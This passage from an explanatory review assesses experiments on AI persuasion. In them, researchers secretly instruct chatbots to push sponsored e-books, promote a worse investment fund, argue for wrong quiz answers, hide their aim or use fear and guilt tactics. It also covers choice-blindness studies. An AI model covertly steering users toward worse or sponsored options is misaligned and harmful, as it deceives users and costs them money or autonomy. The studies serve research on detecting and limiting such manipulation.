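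The figure also doesn't measure how far the assistant moved people from what they would have chosen alone. The researchers left out a neutral group because they expected its result to fall between the other two. Even if they were right, the assistant's effect in each direction would depend on where that result fell. If 50% would have chosen *Norwegian Wood* unaided, the assistant moved people by 18 points in each direction. If 66% would have, it moved them by 2 points when promoting that book and 34 when promoting the other.

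### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues used a more realistic shop, with a real product at stake. They invited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to choose one of 5,495 Kindle titles to receive. In the chat versions, participants described what they wanted to one of five leading language models. The model searched the catalogue, which returned the five closest matches each time, and software secretly marked one of the five as sponsored at random. There were five conditions:

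- **Search with placement:** an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first.
- **Chat with placement:** the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion:** the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take the sponsored book.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot did the same, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label.
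- **Concealed persuasion:** the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in keeping after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
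| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share who chose a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%. The five models did not differ significantly.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books in almost every conversation and wrote about 67 more words about each of them than about the others. Caveats and discouraging remarks were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of the other books. Conversations with more of this discouragement were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, but the researchers did not vary the tactics, so something else about those conversations may explain the link. If discouragement does work, it could be especially useful in a preference-reversal test,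 where the agent has only one favourite to talk down.

Steering was probably easier here than it would be with Nadia's prizes, because all five books on each list, including the sponsored one, matched the shopper's request.

### Were the buyers convinced?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead, a simple version of the cash questions described earlier. Salvi and colleagues reasoned that people who had merely given in to pressure would readily take the money. Participants kept their books at similar rates in all five conditions, so the researchers concluded that the chatbots had created "genuine conviction".

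The evidence that a chatbot can steer these choices is weaker than it sounds. About two thirds of participants took a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. Even on the search page, where promotion had little effect, 67% gave up their book. So most people valued even a freely chosen book at less than a dollar, and they can't have lost much by being steered to another one.

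The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the rates were equal. People in the persuasion condition kept their books 4.6 percentage points more often than people who used the search page (95% confidence interval −4.7 to +13.8). That rules out a large fall in how much people valued their books, but not a modest one. In the researchers' favour, the data show no sign of a fall, since all three persuasion groups kept their books slightly more often than either placement group.

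A bigger problem is that these rates combine people who took a sponsored book with people who didn't. Suppose that in the persuasion condition, 30% of those who took a sponsored book kept it, compared with 50% of those who took another book. The overall rate would be 0.61 × 30% + 0.39 × 50%, or about 38%, which matches the observed rate. The average can therefore look normal even if people who followed the chatbot were less attached to their books. A more direct test would let people exchange the sponsored book for another title on the same list.

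The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In the persuasion condition, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, while 5 moved the other way, so the share keeping a book fell by 5.2 points. Salvi and colleagues interpret this drop as a reaction against manipulation, and point out that most people still kept their book. But the share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had described every book neutrally, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. Some participants may have taken the cash because they had just read that the study was about manipulation and thought taking it was the sensible response.

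The researchers later found they could not deliver the e-books, so they paid people the retail price of the book instead. This does not affect the results, because everyone had chosen believing the books were real. However, those who kept their book ended up with much more money than those who took the dollar.

### When one option is always worse

The e-book experiment can't show that anyone chose badly, because people like different books. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering two investment funds, one of which was *dominated*, meaning that the other paid more whatever the market did. Anyone who wants more money should avoid the dominated fund regardless of how they feel about risk, so the researchers could identify mistakes without asking about preferences.

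For example, suppose two funds track the same shares and an investor pays the same amount, *x* euros, into one of them every month. Fund A takes €1 from each payment and 4% of the final value. Fund B takes €4 from each payment and 1% of the final value. If each euro invested grows to *g* euros, a single payment ends up worth:

- Fund A: 0.96 × (*x* − 1) × *g*
- Fund B: 0.99 × (*x* − 4) × *g*

The market affects both funds through the same *g*, so it can't change which one is ahead. They are equal when 0.96*x* − 0.96 = 0.99*x* − 3.96, which gives *x* = 100. Fund A is better for payments below €100, and Fund B is better for payments above €100. With payments of €60, the investor gets 56.64*g* from A and 55.44*g* from B.

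In general, if the funds take a share *α* of the final value and a fixed fee *β* from each payment, the break-even payment is

*x* = [*β*_B(1 − *α*_B) − *β*_A(1 − *α*_A)] / (*α*_A − *α*_B)

Greubel and colleagues used two funds, one with a fee of 2 units plus 9% and the other with a fee of 6 units plus 3%, so the fees were equal for a payment of about 67 units. Participants received 100 units in each of six rounds and decided how much to invest per round before they saw the exact fees, so the advice could affect only their choice of fund.

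The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini model, and a random draw decided which fund it would promote. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it chose correctly in 99% of 1,000 tests. The bad advice therefore came from its instructions, not from an inability to do the sums. Other investors received advice from a person or from a chatbot that the researchers presented as their bank's.

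| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Investors most often sent just one message.

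The researchers ran the treatments on different days, so the comparison with the no-advice group is not strictly randomised. Adjusting for differences between participants changed the two effects only slightly, to 21.6 and 30.2 points. The 52.8-point gap between the two directions is firmer evidence, because it depends on the random draw within one treatment.

Comparison with the no-advice group also gives an estimate of how many people abandoned a choice they would otherwise have made. Among those who invested 67 units or more per round, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the neutral chatbot promoted the other one. The chatbot must therefore have changed the choices of about 39 in every 100 people. This is close to what a preference-reversal test measures, although nobody can tell which people changed their choice.

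Only 28.1% of those who invested less chose the better fund on their own, perhaps because many just looked for the lower percentage fee. When a chatbot promoted the better fund to people in this group, at least 74% chose it.

Choosing the worse fund cost these investors very little. In each round, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and otherwise fell by 10%, and 400 units were worth £1. On those figures, the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, and about a penny if she invested 60 units per round. Investors couldn't easily have worked this out, so they may have taken the choice more seriously than the stakes warranted. Still, someone choosing a pension fund has much more reason to check a chatbot's arithmetic.

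### Do people notice, and does a label help?

In Salvi and colleagues' persuasion condition, only 22.3% of shoppers reported noticing any bias. About 80% of the titles those shoppers said the chatbot had favoured were sponsored. Detection accuracy, which combines these two figures and counts people who noticed nothing as zero, was 17.9% with ordinary persuasion, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% with concealed persuasion. It was 2.9% for search placement and 3.6% for chat placement.

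Hiding the aim made the chatbot less effective, but 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book. They were not significantly more likely to report bias than people in the placement conditions.

In the experiment with the Murakami novels, about 61% of participants noticed that the assistant was trying to influence them. This is not good evidence that people were better at detecting steering in 2024, because Werner and colleagues had told everyone in advance that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and they paid a £2 bonus for correct answers about the steering. They also had no neutral assistant, so we can't tell how many people would have suspected one of steering anyway. The assistant influenced the choices of both those who noticed and those who didn't, though its effect may have been somewhat smaller on the first group (p = 0.09).

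Warnings and labels had no clear effect on shoppers' choices either. In the e-book experiment, sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with them, but the confidence interval ran from a 15.2-point fall to a 3.8-point rise, so labels might make a worthwhile difference or none at all. The researchers collected the labelled data about two weeks after the unlabelled data, so some of the difference could come from who signed up. Even a 15-point fall would have left sponsored choices at 46%, far above the 26.8% with a neutral chatbot.

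Only 39.9% of the people who saw the labels reported any bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have felt that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias.

Greubel and colleagues tested a different kind of disclosure, telling investors that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. The bank's chatbot was about as persuasive as the neutral one. But investors did not know which fund would earn the other participant the bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to correct for the advice. Naming the fund might have helped more, although the labels in the e-book experiment named the promoted books and still had no clear effect.

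Dissatisfaction would be a weak warning sign too. Investors rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues instead propose checking the recommendations themselves. A firm would have to justify recommending a product if an equivalent one always paid more. That could work for index funds but not for novels, because nobody can prove that recommending a particular novel is wrong.

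### How do paid human persuaders compare?

The human advisers in the fund experiment earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. Advisers without financial training were clearly less persuasive than the bank's chatbot, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one.

The evidence that chatbots beat professionals is weak. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, and the researchers identified these professionals by the job each had listed on a recruitment site. With the two chatbot treatments combined, chatbots led professionals by 6.4 points for the better fund, which was only weakly significant, and by 3.6 points for the worse one, which was not significant.

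Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for the reason for the chatbot's advantage. Investors sent about as many messages to humans as to chatbots, and both kinds of adviser mostly talked about fees. The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each transcript was, and these ratings accounted for much of the advantage. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's messages, so its ratings might have been biased towards its own style, but a model from another company gave similar results.

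*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared paid human persuaders with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In its first study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and the most accurate could win £10. The quiz takers were split into three groups: 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude. For each question, a random draw determined whether the persuader would argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders could earn money when quiz takers gave the answer they had argued for.

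Quiz takers gave the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a human did. These rates include people who already knew the right answer and heard a persuader argue for it, so they don't isolate the effect of persuasion. The comparison with people who worked alone is more useful.

| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
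|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about a point with each further question, while the human persuaders' influence stayed about the same. Each quiz taker kept the same persuader, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so people may have learned to distrust Claude. A test of a single choice may therefore overstate how well a chatbot would persuade someone who uses it repeatedly and can see when its advice is bad.

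About 91% of the people who talked to Claude recognised it as an AI, so it did not need to pass for a person to succeed. But like the people who did memory tasks with Pepper, they were looking for correct answers, so the same arguments might be less persuasive in a choice between prizes.

### Does steering affect what people do with their money?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested whether steering an opinion also affects a later decision about money. Its 10,101 participants, from the UK, the US and India, first rated their position on a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. The others read cards that favoured one side.

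Participants decided only afterwards whether to risk part of a bonus. They could donate it to a campaign group, stake it on their investment plan or give it up for a trial of the supplement. The groups, investments and supplements were invented, but participants did not learn this until the end.

In the investment task, the model persuaded significantly more people to commit money than the cards did, but it did not do so in the other two tasks. In the policy task, it changed more people's opinions and persuaded more people to agree to sign a petition, but it did not significantly increase donations. Advice also had no detectable effect on donations in the lottery experiment, although the chatbot there had nothing to promote.

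The comparison with one-sided cards probably makes the model look weaker than a comparison with no persuasion would, because it measures only what the conversation added to a biased text. The cards were especially effective for health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups, and this may partly explain why the model did worst there.

The researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with some participants. In the policy task, it used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. Across the three topics, the instruction to manipulate usually made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Sabour and colleagues also found that giving a model a list of tactics had no detectable effect beyond that of giving it a hidden aim.

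### Comparing the effects on one scale

These experiments have different starting points, so odds are again a fairer measure than percentage points. The table, calculated from the published percentages, shows how much each agent multiplied the odds that a person would choose the promoted option.

| Experiment and agent | Promoted option | Share choosing it without persuasion | Share choosing it with persuasion | Odds multiplied by |
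|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, persuading chatbot | Sponsored book | 26.8% | 61.2% | 4.3 |
| Salvi and colleagues, concealed persuasion | Sponsored book | 26.8% | 40.7% | 1.9 |
| Greubel and colleagues, neutral chatbot | Better fund | 63.7% | 87.2% | 3.9 |
| Greubel and colleagues, neutral chatbot | Worse fund | 36.3% | 65.6% | 3.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude | Right answer | 70.2% | 82.4% | 2.0 |
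| Liu and colleagues, Claude | Wrong answer | 29.8% | 44.9% | 1.9 |

On this scale, the fund chatbot was at least as good at helping people as at misleading them. Its helpful effect looked smaller in percentage points because most investors already chose the better fund, which left less room for improvement. The effects were smaller in the quiz, where people often knew the answer already.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of what a chatbot might achieve in Nadia's experiment, where 8% of people take their third choice without persuasion. Multiplying the odds by 4.3 would raise that to about 27%, and multiplying them by 1.9 would raise it to about 14%. Both estimates assume that someone who has just ranked another prize first is as easy to persuade as someone who has not yet chosen. The survey experiments described earlier suggest that people who have already ranked the prizes would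 be harder to persuade, so the real figures could well be lower.

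## Does a changed choice mean a changed preference?

A comparison group can show that an agent caused some people to switch, but not why they switched. For example, Nadia may leave with the notebook even though she still likes the coffee better.

### Four reasons for the same switch

Before she meets the robot, Nadia values the coffee at €3.00 and the notebook at €2.60. She might take the notebook because refusing feels rude (compliance), because the robot tells her something useful, such as that the paper is waterproof (learning), or because it offers her €0.50 to take it (payment). The robot's enthusiasm might also make the notebook more appealing to her, even though she learns nothing new about it (liking).

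Four more measurements can help tell these explanations apart. The experimenter can let her choose again in private, with the robot gone and no bonus on offer. She can rank the prizes again a week later, or name a price for swapping the notebook for the coffee. Other participants can read the robot's facts on a printed card.

| Explanation | Private second choice | Ranking a week later | Swapping back to the coffee | Effect of the card on other people |
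|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Coffee | Coffee first | She would pay up to €0.40 | Few switch |
| Learning | Notebook | Notebook first, if she remembers the facts | She would want money | About as many switch |
| Payment | Coffee | Coffee first | She would pay up to €0.40 if she kept the bonus | Few switch unless the card offers the bonus |
| Liking | Notebook | Notebook first, if the liking lasts | She would want money | Few switch |

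In the earlier example, the switch rate was 30% with the robot and 8% without it. Suppose that when both groups choose again in private, the rates are 18% and 8%. The persuasion effect falls from 22 percentage points to 10, and compliance could explain the 12-point drop. If 14% of people who only read the card take the notebook, the facts account for about 6 of the remaining 10 points. The other 4 might come from liking, or from people paying more attention to a robot than to a card.

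Nadia's second choice has to affect what she receives, so a random draw should decide which of her two choices she gets. She shouldn't know beforehand that she will choose again, because then she could please the robot with her first choice and correct it with her second.

The swap price needs its own comparison group. People tend to ask more for something they own than they would have paid for it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. Nadia might want money to give up the notebook even if the robot had no effect on how much she liked it. To show how much of her price comes from owning the notebook, the experiment could give it to some people at random and ask them to name a swap price too.

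The explanations can also overlap. Nadia might take the notebook to be polite and then come to like it, since Enisman and colleagues found that choosing something tends to make people like it more. That effect may depend on whether she feels the choice was hers. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people liked an option more after an arbitrary choice, but only if they believed that they, not a computer, had made the choice.

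Some evidence suggests that people respond to an agent's reasons and don't simply comply. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. If people were only being polite, poor reasons would not have this effect, because they don't make a request any less awkward to refuse.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

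It would be easier to ask Nadia why she switched. But people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 cases (13%). The figure was at most 26% when it included everyone who later said that something had been wrong. The researchers named this effect *choice blindness*.

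Independent raters found that people explained the swapped choices with as much emotion, detail and confidence as their real ones. Some gave reasons that could not have led to their original choice, such as liking the woman's dark hair when they had chosen a blonde.

The effect also occurs with things people buy. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents and asked them to sample their "choice" again. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign. People noticed at most 22% of the altered answers.

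### Do preferences follow the false choice?

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people, then let them choose from the same pairs again with no swaps. People chose the same face as before 93.3% of the time when they had received the face they picked, but only 56.6% when they had received the other one.

This design avoids Chen and Risen's objection, because the researchers decided which face each person would seem to have chosen. The figure was even lower, at 43.8%, for swaps that people did not notice, but that is a less reliable guide to the effect, since people may have missed the swap because they had no strong preference.

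People had also spent longer looking at the swapped face, which might have made them like it more. In a second experiment, the researchers openly handed some people the face they had rejected and let them look at it for ten seconds. These people later repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the people the researchers had tricked. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the test overstated the certainty because it treated three answers from each person as independent.

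The effect may not last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a similar computer-based experiment in Singapore. They measured how much more attractive people found the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected. The figures below show this difference in standard deviations for the 25 people who rated the faces both times.

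| What people did after choosing | Lead of the original choice, same day | Lead about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The swap reduced the original favourite's lead on the first day but didn't eliminate it, so on average people still preferred the face they had picked. Two weeks later, the swap made no detectable difference. Taya and colleagues also criticise the Lund researchers for always asking people to rate the supposedly chosen face first. People who simply gave whichever face came first a higher rating would have seemed to change their preference.

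Political opinions seem to shift for longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people rated policies from 0 to 100, and a tablet then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. When they rated those policies again shortly afterwards, 73% of their answers were on the altered side. A week later, 41% still were. Among unaltered answers, 11% had moved to the opposite side at the first re-rating and 12% a week later.

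People had been less sure to begin with of the answers whose alterations they accepted. A fairer comparison also includes the altered answers that people corrected, because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. In that comparison, the average shift was about 13 points at first and about 5 points a week later. Some of the remaining shift could come from people remembering an answer they thought they had given.

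### Did people really fail to notice?

Participants might notice a swap without reporting it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen when they are surprised. In two experiments with 64 people in total, pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them. People often admitted later that they had noticed a swap but hadn't reported it. The Lund group had earlier found wider pupils only when people reported the swap. The newer result is uncertain for swaps that people never reported, because only 11 people in the first experiment contributed data on them.

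Other evidence suggests that people keep quiet out of deference. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, staged a computer crash during the task and had an actor fix it either confidently or clumsily. On the next swap, 44% of participants reported the mismatch after the clumsy fix, compared with 11% after the confident one. By the last swap, the difference was no longer significant.

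*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident in altered answers even when they did not notice the change. Unlike the Swedish research, it found no change in voting intentions.

If people noticed the swap but politely said nothing, they may have kept up the pretence when they chose again. Johansson and colleagues reply that preferences changed much less when people reported the swap. But this doesn't answer the objection, because people who hid that they had noticed would be in the group that hadn't reported it. I think some preference change is still likely, because Taya and colleagues found a shift when people rated each face separately, several minutes later. It is unclear how much of the larger effect in Lund was due to politeness.

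### What is the point of asking why?

People's explanations are weak evidence of what caused a choice, whether they miss the swap or politely ignore it. If Nadia says she took the notebook for its paper, she may be right, or she may have thought of the paper only when the experimenter asked. The experimenter can test her explanation by telling other people about the paper without using a robot.

An explanation may also make a preference look more changed than it is. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* analysed what people said after failing to detect that they had received the wrong option. Only 20% of the responses implied a significant change of preference, while 62% were consistent with the original preference.

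Asking for reasons may itself affect preferences. When people in Strandberg and colleagues' experiment accepted an altered answer, their opinions shifted by about 17 points if they only confirmed the answer and about 26 if they also explained it. A second experiment with 232 people found the same pattern. However, the difference in the first experiment was not significant when the analysis included the answers that people corrected. Experimenters should still ask Nadia for her reasons only after her private second choice. If they plan to follow up a week later, they could ask only a random half of people for reasons, to see whether explaining the choice made it last.

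Researchers also shouldn't rely on a participant's memory of what she used to prefer. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports that when people had accepted an altered questionnaire answer, 68% of the answers they later remembered had moved in the direction of the alteration, while they remembered unaltered answers differently only 19% of the time. A ranking recorded before the persuasion attempt is much better evidence than asking her afterward which option she used to prefer.

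### Can a system that learns preferences also shape them?

Franklin and Ashton argue that robots can change people's preferences because preferences often follow behaviour. A robot whose goal is to predict its user could then succeed by making her more predictable. They think robots pose a greater risk than recommendation software because people respond socially to a physical robot.

Suppose a robot in Nadia's kitchen offers her tea one morning, and she accepts to be polite. The robot records that she likes tea and offers it more often, and within a month she drinks little else. Its records would look the same whether she had always liked tea, had grown to like it or was still being polite. Like the experimenter, the robot has to guess why she chose tea, but it also acts on its guess, which affects what she chooses next.

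A one-session experiment can test whether an agent changes a person's behaviour. Adding a private second choice and a later ranking can also test whether the person's preferences change. The choice-blindness results suggest that they sometimes do, though the shift may be small and fade within weeks. But behaviour can also change without a change in preference. If Nadia takes the notebook because the robot pays her €0.50, she may still want the coffee as much as before. Franklin and Ashton therefore overstate the case when they conclude that any change in behaviour caused by a robot creates new preferences.

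Most of the agents in these experiments promoted a fixed option and learned nothing from people's choices, so their results can't show whether influence builds up as a system adapts. To test that, researchers could spend several weeks giving some people a robot that learns from their choices and others a robot that makes random offers. Everyone would rank the options privately at the start, and again some time after the robot had gone. If the learning robot shapes preferences, its users' rankings should move further towards whatever it happened to offer early on.

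### Is taking a lower-ranked option a harm?

A switch can leave Nadia better or worse off. The table compares what she ends up with to the €3.00 coffee she would have taken had she not met the robot.

| Why she takes the notebook | What she ends up with | Compared with the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to be polite | €2.60 | €0.40 worse |
| She learns a true fact that makes it worth €3.20 to her | €3.20 | €0.20 better |
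| She believes a false claim | €2.60 | €0.40 worse |
| The robot adds €0.50 | €3.10 | €0.10 better |
| The robot would take €0.50 if she kept the coffee | €2.60 | €0.40 worse |
| She comes to like it as much as something worth €3.20 | €2.60 by her old taste, €3.20 by her new one | Depends on which taste counts |

Even the losses need some interpretation. If refusing the robot would have bothered Nadia more than losing €0.40, she was right to be polite, though she would have been better off without the robot. In the last row, no measurement can settle whether her old or new taste should count. Franklin and Ashton similarly point out that when a person's preferences differ between situations, it is hard to say which is the true one.

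The robot influences Nadia in every row, because she would otherwise have taken the coffee. Whether it manipulates her depends on its methods. In ordinary usage, manipulation involves things like lying, hiding an aim or exploiting someone's guilt. Franklin and Ashton use a broader test, under which a robot risks being manipulative if it has a preference about what people do. By that standard, a robot that openly encourages someone to take her medicine would be suspect too.

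Manipulation can also have a good result. The chatbot in the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues had hidden instructions, and more people chose well when those instructions were to promote the better fund. Conversely, an honest adviser can make a mistake that costs someone money.

The persuasion effect measures only influence. To judge whether the agent manipulated people, researchers need to examine what it said, what it left out and whether people knew its aim. It also helps to check whether people stand by their choice once they know that aim, as the e-book researchers did after debriefing them. To judge the outcome, researchers need a standard other than the choice, such as the fees on a fund or a person's health some months later.

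### Influence in daily life

A preference-reversal test usually involves a small prize, one meeting and volunteers. Each of these conditions could make an agent look more or less persuasive than it would be elsewhere. People may give up a favourite mug more readily than a job, but they may also feel less able to judge a job offer than a mug, and so rely more on advice. Volunteers have agreed to listen, whereas most people who noticed the cookie robot in New Zealand walked on.

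Novelty is a particular problem with robots. Franklin and Ashton cite evidence that people follow instructions more readily from a robot than from a tablet because they want to interact with the robot. That interest could wear off after a few weeks at home. But a robot might become more persuasive after months of giving good advice.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on bigger decisions, with 2,302 participants broadly representative of the UK population. Most talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned for a second session two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control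 group.

People reported following the advice long after the conversation, with no bonus for doing so, which makes payment and the awkwardness of refusing a chatbot unlikely explanations. But these are self-reports, and some people may have misremembered or said they followed the advice because it seemed the right answer.

The 16-point difference also doesn't measure persuasion. The control group received fewer suggestions, mostly about hobbies, so the two groups were deciding about different things. The study had no baseline ranking of what people might do, so a woman who already planned to see her doctor would count as following the advice to see one. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which suggests that some weren't just carrying out existing plans, but this is only a correlation.

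A comparison within the advice groups gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. Luettgau and colleagues randomly gave some of the chatbots personal information, such as the participant's age and questionnaire answers. This raised the share of people who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but a chatbot that remembers months of conversations would have much more personal information to use.

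Higher stakes did not seem to make people much more cautious. They reported following more than 60% of the advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, and 62% of those who described their problem as very severe said they had followed the advice. The researchers did not vary the stakes, so people with serious problems may have differed in other ways. A separate model also blocked harmful advice before anyone saw it, so the study can't show how many people would have followed it.

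The advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being over a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, and by the second session there was no detectable difference. In both groups, people who said they had followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who had not, perhaps because they were more ready to make changes in their lives, whatever the chatbot suggested.
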